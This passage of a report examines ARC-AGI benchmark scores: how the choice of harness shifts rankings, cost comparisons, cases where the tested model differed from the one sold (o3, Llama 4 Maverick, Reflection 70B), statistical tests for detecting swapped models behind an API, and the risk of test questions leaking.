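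This last result is odd if the adapter helps mainly by keeping the model's reasoning, because a model that does no private reasoning has none to keep. Either the "none" setting does not switch reasoning off completely, or most of the benefit at that level comes from something else, perhaps compaction or a fuller record of past moves. The foundation tested the features only together, so its results don't separate their effects.

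Runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. This comparison excludes every game that Astra failed with the Standard harness, so it probably understates the difference.

The 99.9% score is the best of six single runs. The adapter runs average 98.3%, which is a fairer estimate of what another run would produce, because nothing suggests that "high" effort is really better than "max". Choosing the best run matters less for the Standard harness, because its score rises steadily from low effort to max.

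#### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misleads

News reports of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

With the Standard harness on both sides, the score rose 55 points in under two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%, a remarkable gain without help from the adapter. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points, so by this calculation the harness accounts for 40% of the gap between the two headline figures.

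The result differs if the harness changes first. If the adapter had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as OpenAI's settings raised its public score, Sol would have reached about 22%, and the harness would account for only 15 of the 92 points, or 16%. The two answers differ because the adapter adds more points to a strong model than to a weak one. No single percentage can therefore describe how much of Astra's advantage came from the harness, and the headline that it came from the harness "not the model" is an overstatement.

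### The order at the top depends on the harness

By December 2026, several models had both Standard and adapter scores. Faisal reports the foundation's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's adapter score below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It must be an adapter score because it is far above Fable's Standard score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
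|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads with the Standard harness but falls behind both versions of Astra with the adapter. A buyer could therefore cite a verified score to justify choosing either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Either lead could be luck, and only a game-by-game comparison could show otherwise. With 55 games, the standard error of the 11-point difference between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness could be as high as 8 points. The adapter scores differ by just over 2 points, and failing one game lowers a score by almost that much. Gemini's Standard score is 31 points below Fable's, a gap less likely to be luck.

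The adapter scores are also too close to the maximum to separate the leading models. The four models' scores span 31 points on the Standard harness but only 2.5 on the adapter. The adapter results support the conclusion that all four can learn these games efficiently when they keep their working memory, but are very weak evidence of which learns them most efficiently.

The foundation's *Results* page makes comparison harder by giving each release only one ARC-AGI-3 score. The same column lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which comes from the adapter, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which comes from the original harness.

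| Model | Listed in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 2.11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 96.37% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | October | 0.42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | October | 5.81% |
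| Inkling 2 Small | November | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |

Without a harness label, readers can't tell how Claude Sonnet 5.5 compares with GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sonnet's 72.4% came from the Standard harness, this mid-sized model scored slightly higher than Astra, but if it came from the adapter, Sonnet scored almost 28 points lower. The foundation promises in its policy to label the harness for every result, and combining the two in one column without labels defeats the purpose of testing both.

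### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Builders of agent systems could study the public games in advance, and they reported near-perfect scores on them before any model scored as high on the hidden games.

The makers of Schema, a harness that works with several models, reported a score of about 99% in the summer of 2026. Schema has the model turn the raw grid into a list of objects, then write a program that predicts the effect of each action. It checks the program against every move recorded so far and revises it when a prediction fails. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to test a plan before acting. These tests don't affect the score directly, because the scoring formula counts only moves in the real game.

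To write a simulator, a model has to discover the rules from a limited number of real moves, which is the main thing the games are supposed to test. The simulator mostly helps afterwards, with planning and keeping track of the state. Schema's result is therefore better evidence of rule discovery than some critics allow when they object that a model with a simulator is no longer taking the same test. However, the result overstates how well the model would plan unaided.

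A more serious problem is how Schema picked its runs. It first used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol at a high effort level. It then reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher effort level, and kept the better score. This rule relied on scores that the benchmark never shows the player. A company could sensibly pass hard jobs to a more expensive model in the same way, but it would need to know which jobs had gone badly.

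NVIDIA reported a score of 100% with Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a system running on Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its chips. AVO stores what it has learned outside the model's conversation, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. AVO received each grid as text and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. VISTA, another system running on Opus 5, took 7,542 moves to complete the same levels.

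AVO is a better example of a general-purpose harness than Schema because it existed before NVIDIA tried it on the games. But NVIDIA still did some ARC-specific preparation, adopting design principles from VISTA for the part that connects AVO to the games.

NVIDIA warns against attributing the 70-point gap between Opus 5's verified 30% and AVO's 100% to the harness alone, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation set-up also differed. Yet it says in its headline that AVO raises Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%, which encourages readers to make that attribution.

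More software does not guarantee a higher score. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and a code tool, and got 5.2% on the public games, according to the community list kept by ARC Prize. A harness can also help only on the games it was built around. Noqta reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a specially built harness, but still scored 0% on another with the same harness.

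Results on hidden games provide stronger evidence that a good harness can make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent entered in this year's Kaggle competition that used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its developers removed parts of the model and stored the rest at lower precision to fit it onto one graphics card. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% in nine hours without internet access.

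That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the two should not be ranked together. The 75.56% comes from Kaggle's "public leaderboard", where "public" refers to the scores, which everyone can see during the contest, and not to the tasks. Its games may not be the 55 used for the verified scores. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, so Frieder's high score was not an isolated result.

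### One interface, or each system as sold?

The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare models under the same conditions, without giving credit for the engineering around them. If every developer could bring its own harness, a high score might reflect months of work by people who understood the games. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with only a minimal interface and its own notes.

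But a minimal interface still suits some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning for a whole task and to continue from a summary when the history gets too long. The Standard harness removes both features, so the model has to put everything important into its notes. A model used to writing such notes will do better, even if it is no better at working out the rules of a game. Some of Fable's lead over Astra could therefore come from better note-taking.

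The comparison with people is also less equal than it looks. The foundation's policy is to test humans and AI systems the same way as far as possible. Its human testers had no code tool or notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and people would do badly at these games without that memory. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

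As with coding tests, running each system as it is sold gives a score closer to what customers will get. Astra scored higher for less money, so the objection that special settings raise scores only by using more computing does not apply to it.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot see what the provider does. The foundation passes back the hidden reasoning without being able to read it, and the provider writes the software that summarises the history. Even if a provider offers that software to every customer, it could have tuned it for long puzzle games. A small developer whose API lacks such features would have only its Standard score, and readers might think its model is weaker when it only lacks the software.

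Testing models through the same interface doesn't make them equally prepared, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The article cites tests on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although it had beaten the Fable models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

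Ning thought this pattern fitted training on the genre, but could not tell what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game might be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Kamradt's caution about the single game is fair, but the smaller gain across the whole collection is still a reason to doubt that Opus 5's reasoning improved as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score did.

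The Standard harness is currently better for ranking models from different providers, mainly because it still separates the leading models. Its scores measure reasoning and note-taking together, not reasoning alone. The adapter score is better evidence of what a system can do for a customer, and it is unfair to treat a low Standard score as if the developer's product had that memory problem. Claims about progress over time require testing the old and new models on the same harness. Sol and Astra can be compared this way only on the Standard harness, because the foundation has not published an adapter score for Sol.

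### What does a score cost?

The ARC-AGI leaderboard plots each score against the cost per task. ARC Prize includes cost because it regards solving problems with few resources as part of intelligence. Showing cost also helps with the harness dispute, since it shows which systems reach a high score only by spending far more.

The cost of solving the older puzzles has fallen quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024 at about $27 per puzzle, a cost estimate the foundation later revised. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 88.0% at $0.67 per puzzle, about one-fortieth of the cost 18 months earlier.

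The cost per puzzle fell just as steeply on ARC-AGI-2. Johan Land's system had a verified score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle in February 2026, though failed requests inflated its cost. Four months later, Opus 4.8 at high effort scored 72.1% at $2.74 per puzzle.

Spending more on one model often improves its score only a little. Moving Opus 4.8 from low to maximum effort on ARC-AGI-1 multiplied its cost by three and a half, to $2.33, and raised its score by 4.5 points.

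ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive to run because each game takes many moves, and a model that fails keeps playing until it reaches the limit. Opus 4.8 cost around $180 per game and scored 1.5%. Astra's adapter run at high effort cost less than twice as much and solved almost everything. With the Standard harness, Astra's cheapest run was also its best, because thinking more before each move meant it spent less time on bad moves. Cost per game therefore depends partly on the score, and a low price per token does not guarantee a cheap run.

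After Opus 4.8's run exceeded $10,000, the foundation announced that it would set a hard limit on spending per game. If a game stops when it reaches that limit, the unfinished levels count as zero, and an expensive model loses points it might have earned with a larger budget.

#### Totals that cover different games

Published total costs are easy to misread when runs cover different numbers of tasks. In March, Symbolica (2026) announced an unverified score of 36.08% on the public games for $1,005, using a harness built around Opus 4.6. It compared this with 0.25% for $8,900 using the model alone, so the harness appears to be about nine times cheaper.

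The 0.25% matches the foundation's launch score for Opus 4.6 on the 55 semi-private games. If the $8,900 covered all 55 games, the model alone cost $162 per game, compared with $40 for Symbolica's system on 25 games. The saving per game is then fourfold, which is still large, but more than half of the advertised ratio came from playing fewer games.

Among entries on the public games, cost and score are almost unrelated. DreamTeam scored 38.1% in May 2026 at a cost of $18,000, and Retrodict scored 99.9% in July for $654. Retrodict could use newer models, and neither figure includes development costs.

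#### What a retail price measures

The leaderboard uses retail prices, so a model's cost can change even when its behaviour does not. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The price of cached input (text the provider processed in an earlier request) fell from $1.00 to $0.40.

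Cached input affects the cost of long games because the model rereads its history on every move. A game that used 50 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $170 at GPT-6 Astra's prices and $116 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. On a leaderboard, the newer model would look 32% more efficient even if it produced the same text.

Some of the fall in prices reflects better models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, matched it on a combined index of benchmarks at about 15% of the cost per task. A price list doesn't show how much of such a saving comes from cheaper computing and how much from the developer accepting a lower profit.

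Retail prices are also hard to compare with the computing costs of systems that run on rented or donated hardware. The winner of last year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its computing cost at $0.20 per puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Flash later scored 61.4% at a retail price of $0.04 per puzzle. Only the DeepSeek figure includes the provider's profit or loss, so the fivefold difference is approximate.

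The choice of cost measure matters most in comparisons with people. Astra's best run cost 27 times as much per game as the foundation paid its human testers. In its post on Astra, ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by the brain is a closer match for the cost of running an AI, and puts it at 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, Astra costs about 500,000 times as much. But this compares the cost of a person's energy with the full retail price of a model, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. A fair comparison would need the electricity Astra used, which OpenAI's price list does not include.

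## Is the model that was tested the model that customers get?

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a record score on its ARC-AGI benchmark for an OpenAI model called o3. Four months later, OpenAI released a model under the same name that scored much lower on the benchmark. The scores differed because these were two different models, and OpenAI never sold the one that set the record.

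### The o3 that nobody could buy

The foundation tested the preview on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at two levels of computing that OpenAI chose. The preview scored 75.7% with six separate runs per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 runs, which took about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

ARC Prize's token counts show that the larger run used its extra computing to make far more attempts, not longer ones. The two runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. With an ordinary API request, the model usually makes one attempt. ARC Prize could only guess how the system settled on an answer, and suggested that some kind of evaluator model guided the search.

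The cost of these runs is also a guess. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. In March 2025 it recalculated the costs at the price of o1-pro, and in December 2025 at the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. At that rate, the smaller run cost $2,680 and the larger one $456,000. ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of the table in December, because it lists a run on public puzzles at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At $600, the smaller semi-private run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so whether the preview qualified depended on which model's price ARC Prize used.

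ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model OpenAI released in April scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, and these counted as wrong. Correct answers to all seven would have raised the score to 60%. The gap between 53% and the preview's 75.7% is about three and a half standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

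At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier, and it expected the score to fall as harder ones came in. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been between about 30% and 93%, so these tests don't show how close the released model came to the preview at its best.

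OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested, that it accepted images as well as text, and that it had less computing power available per answer. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that OpenAI described it as smaller overall.

The last difference was in the training data. OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model on them directly. In its December post, ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, which exists for that purpose. In its April post, it wrote 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include public evaluation puzzles too. The December wording is more specific and probably correct. Either way, the semi-private puzzles were a fair test of whether the training carried over to new puzzles.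 But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders don't know how much the training added to the score.

The preview result still showed that a system existed in December 2024 that could solve most of a set of unpublished puzzles if someone paid for enough computing. The foundation called this a breakthrough, but it also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The result did not show that OpenAI could sell such a system at a reasonable price, and a company that had planned to buy one that spring would have been disappointed. Customers eventually got that level of performance far more cheaply from later models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

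### A special version for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick stood second on the LMArena leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena see two anonymous answers to their prompt and pick the better one, and these votes determine the ranking. The version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download, though both existed at the same time. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the match-ups, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the leaderboard version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. When LMArena added the standard version, it came 32nd.

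Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and the name of the leaderboard entry ended in "Experimental". LMArena's rules did not forbid customised entries, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta left out the fact that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policy.

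The fall from second to 32nd looks worse than it was, because neighbouring models often have very close ratings. Style was probably not the whole explanation, because the experimental version dropped only to fifth when LMArena applied its statistical correction for length and formatting. Some complaints about Maverick on other sites may have been unrelated to the leaderboard version, since Meta blamed them on hosting companies that were still getting their set-ups right.

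### An API that outsiders could not match

Reflection 70B is a more troubling case because outsiders could not establish which model had produced its best results. Matt Shumer of the start-up OthersideAI announced it in September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. Artificial Analysis tested the public release, which did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and then a private API, which did much better. People who ran the released weights could not reproduce the announced scores.

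Users on Hugging Face, the site that hosted the weights, alleged that the API was passing requests to a different model. Some of the API's replies had identified the model as a variant of Anthropic's Claude. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reports that Shumer apologised. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data, said that he couldn't explain the Claude replies either, and that the benchmark scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far". Chaudhary later published a post-mortem and the model files. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that Shumer was still trying to validate the results at that point.

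The failure to reproduce the scores is much stronger evidence than the replies about Claude. A model's account of its own identity is unreliable, and anyone who controls the hidden instructions can change it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, and most of the time the models then gave that name. Without such an instruction, the models usually named the right family but rarely gave their correct size.

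The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* reports that OthersideAI checked its training data for overlap with the benchmarks. That guards against contamination, but it doesn't help if the scores came from a different model.

### Watching an endpoint for changes

People discovered Reflection's problem because its weights were public. For a closed model, a tester has only the API and its version name. A dated name identifies the model the provider intends to serve, but does not prove that the provider is serving it.

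Rerunning a benchmark regularly can show whether a model has changed, but it is expensive and misses small changes. DailyBench tried it on five models and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Repeating a tiny probe is cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens, which some APIs return. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers compared 24-hour averages and looked for sudden jumps. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents.

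Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, for which users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is reassuring, but the method only works on APIs that return probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter did. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

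A newer method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts where two first words are nearly tied, so that a model at temperature zero sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and the same word then comes first every time. If the two words are equally likely, three replies in a row will be identical a quarter of the time by luck. If five such prompts each give three identical replies, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

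The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer one twice its size. The method suits cheap open-weight models best. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first word. It also relies on very low temperatures, which Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts.

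### A swap test, worked through

A company that resells access to someone else's model could serve a cheaper one from the first day, so testers would see no change over time. To catch this, a tester needs to compare the reseller's replies with those from an endpoint they already trust, such as the developer's own API.

The simplest such test uses the answers language models give when asked to pick a colour or a number at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and these differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked a trusted endpoint five questions of this kind 1,000 times each and stored the count for each answer. They then asked the suspect endpoint each question 50 times.

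Here is an invented result for one question, "Pick red, blue or green":

| Answer | Trusted endpoint (1,000 replies) | Suspect endpoint (50 replies) | Expected from the suspect if both serve the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Blue | 300 | 20 | 15.2 |
| Green | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected counts come from pooling all 1,050 replies. Red makes up 620 of them, or 59%, and 59% of 50 is 29.5. The tester then measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones:

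χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The suspect endpoint's three counts contribute 8.9 to this sum and the trusted endpoint's contribute 0.4, for a total of 9.3. With three possible answers, two endpoints serving the same model would differ at least this much only about 0.9% of the time (the p-value).

A tester who asks five questions has five chances of an odd result, so the most suspicious p-value can't stand alone. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value to tan(π(½ − *p*)), take the average *T*, and convert it back with ½ − arctan(*T*)/π. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four questions gave p-values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the combined p-value would be 4.7%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The tester would conclude that the endpoints differ. (At this threshold, about one honest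 endpoint in twenty will also fail, so a careful tester repeats the test before accusing anyone.)

The researchers tried this on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, an audit of 250 requests reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each of those audits cost less than five cents.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had already applied the same principle to longer text. They collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from each endpoint and counted how often two replies had the same token in the same position. If replies from one endpoint match each other more closely than they match the other endpoint's replies, the two endpoints are probably serving different things. In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration about three-quarters of the time.

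"Model Equality Testing" audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. Others can check the result using the published code and data.

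The unofficial resale market looks worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. In such a check, a match with another model suggests substitution but does not prove it. The researchers also found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, so some of those papers may report results from a different model than the one they name.

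### When these tests fail

A failed swap test means that something differs, but it may not be the model. Miao and colleagues kept the same model behind an endpoint and changed its settings. Adding an instruction to DeepSeek Flash, such as to answer in lower case, produced a mismatch at least 99% of the time. Adding a persona to GPT-6 Sol always produced one. Testers therefore have to match every setting they can, but a reseller's hidden instructions can still make the genuine model fail the test. Customers might want to know about those instructions anyway, but they are a separate problem from a swapped model.

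Compressed models are hard to detect because they behave almost like the originals. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision to save money. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish compressed models from full ones, but they did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues' method also did poorly on smaller models. On larger ones it worked when every request went to the compressed version, but did no better than chance when only a fifth did. Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%. A substitution too subtle to detect on these short tests probably wouldn't change a benchmark score much, but it could matter more on long tasks, where small errors can build up.

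A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Fixed public probes are the easiest to recognise, as are published benchmark questions. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a provider trying to evade it. They saw more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

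None of the swap tests described here checks whether the customer got the reasoning effort they paid for, because they only identify the model. Comparing token counts catches accidental errors, but a dishonest reseller can alter the counts. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that needs neither the counts nor a trusted endpoint. The tester sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort they paid for and once at a lower level. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. Leaving out ties, the higher setting would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time.

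Six of the seven audited resellers failed for at least one model. Some had lowered the effort, and others had raised it on cheap requests, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token. The method works only where more effort produces visibly better answers, and 7 of the 27 models in the study never passed. A pass is also weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because a reseller that delivered "high" to a customer who had paid for "max" would still beat a control at "low".

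For a closed model, the trusted endpoint is normally the developer's own API, so a swap test can catch a reseller substituting another model but can't catch the developer doing so. At best, an outsider can compare the developer's service with its earlier responses. This would be practical for previews like o3's: a tester with early access could ask the preview a few multiple-choice questions, store the answer counts, and repeat the questions on the day of release. A mismatch could come from a new system prompt rather than a changed model, but it would be reason enough to retest the product before quoting the preview's score.

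## Can test questions stay secret once a developer's servers have seen them?

To test a closed model, whose weights only the developer holds, evaluators have to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer also has the most to gain from a high score. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its main test set "semi-private" for this reason, and acknowledges in its testing policy that some tasks may leak over time.

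The foundation sends ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without their answers, but this gives little protection. At the typical pace of the people who solved them in testing, one employee could write an answer key for all 120 puzzles in under five hours. An ARC-AGI-3 run reveals more, because the provider receives every grid and move, and the record of a winning run is a solution.

### How a score can be inflated

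Contamination covers several different problems, and a hidden test set stops only some of them.

| Route | What the developer uses | Does a hidden set stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The hidden tasks themselves | Only if they never reach the developer |
| Training on public tasks | Published tasks and answers | It makes memorised answers useless, but the model keeps its practice |
| Training on imitations | New tasks in the same style | No |
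| Picking the best version | Only the scores | Not if the developer can retest often |

Test questions can leak by accident. A provider might store requests for debugging and later draw training data from the same logs without noticing that they contain a benchmark. Occasionally a developer has the questions by agreement, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had paid for.

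Training on public tasks is often legitimate, as it was for OpenAI's o3 preview. A hidden test set prevents a model from reproducing memorized answers, but the model still benefits from having learned what kinds of rules the designers prefer.

Imitation tasks are the hardest problem, because a developer can make them without ever seeing a hidden task. The Decoder outlined how a company could have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 once the format was public. Workers could label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar games, and the company could then train its model by rewarding exploration and rule discovery. The Decoder offered this as a plausible explanation for Claude Opus 5's jump in July 2026, but gave no evidence that Anthropic had done it. The method works on the older puzzles, where the winner of the 2025 Kaggle contest relied heavily on artificially generated data, according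 to *ARC Prize 2025*.

Whether such training inflates a score is debatable. If it makes a model better at working out unfamiliar rules in any domain, the higher score is deserved. If it helps only with coloured grids, the score still accurately measures skill with coloured grids but no longer supports a claim about learning new things.

A developer can even gain from a hidden set it has never seen, by testing several versions of a model and picking the best score. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, roughly the spread in repeated runs of the 2025 contest winner. The best of the ten will score about three points too high on average. The foundation tells providers that its tests are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.

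### Promises not to keep the data

Zero data retention is an agreement that a provider will not store what a tester sends. The foundation requires it from every provider it tests, signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, and tries to build personal trust with researchers and leaders at the labs. These measures probably prevent most accidental leaks. But a tester cannot check compliance from outside, since an API that stores prompts can return the same answers as one that deletes them.

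A provider can also stop offering the agreement. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A few approved reviewers can read it in cases such as an automated warning, and the system permanently logs each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

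These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they conflicted with the foundation's rule. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The precautions therefore delayed an independent check on one of the strongest models available.

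Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September, after businesses in regulated industries complained that they could not use the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while Anthropic prepared a new system, which will store the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. This could suit a benchmark keeper such as the foundation well, since it would hold the stored copy itself. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. Willing advises customers to ask what "zero retention" covers, since a provider may still keep logs, metadata or safety signals. For a tester, a safety log that quotes a puzzle poses the same risk as a stored prompt.

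ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two sides must have agreed on terms for those puzzles. It lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or 5.1, and the first Fable model with one is 5.2, from November. Data retention may be the reason, but Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen has no ARC-AGI-3 score either, and the games are expensive to run.

The risk also grows with the number of companies involved. From June to November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 releases from 14 developers. If each developer had a 2% chance of keeping a usable copy of the puzzles, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. Unless the copy spread, it would inflate only that company's scores, and outsiders would struggle to identify the company.

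### New tasks, and sometimes a new format

The foundation's other main defence is to release a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year, so that leaked tasks stop being useful. This helps less when the new version resembles the old one. ARC-AGI-2 had new hidden puzzles, which made a stolen copy of the old ones nearly useless. But it kept the grid format and reused 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, so years of practice with coloured grids still helped.

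ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019, so the scores from its launch in March 2026 were less affected than usual by training on similar questions. Some training was still possible, because the foundation had put some preview games online by December 2025. Any model developed since the launch could have trained on the 25 public games and on imitations of them.

### Does the gap work as an alarm?

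The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. Anyone can train on the public tasks, and a model that has done so should score higher on them than on the semi-private ones. The foundation treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that models have become overfitted to them.

The invented cases below test this reasoning. There are two equally hard sets of 120 puzzles, one public and one hidden.

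| Case | Public score | Hidden score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model solves half of all new puzzles | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| It has also memorised half of the public puzzles | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| In addition, a fifth of the hidden puzzles have leaked | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| The model has trained only on imitations, and now solves 65% of new puzzles | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| A much better model solves 96% of new puzzles and has memorised half of the public ones | 98% | 96% | 2 |

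The leak narrows the gap from 25 points to 15, as the foundation expects. But genuine improvement narrows it to 2, so a shrinking gap could mean either a leak or a better model. Imitation training creates no gap, because it helps equally with both sets.

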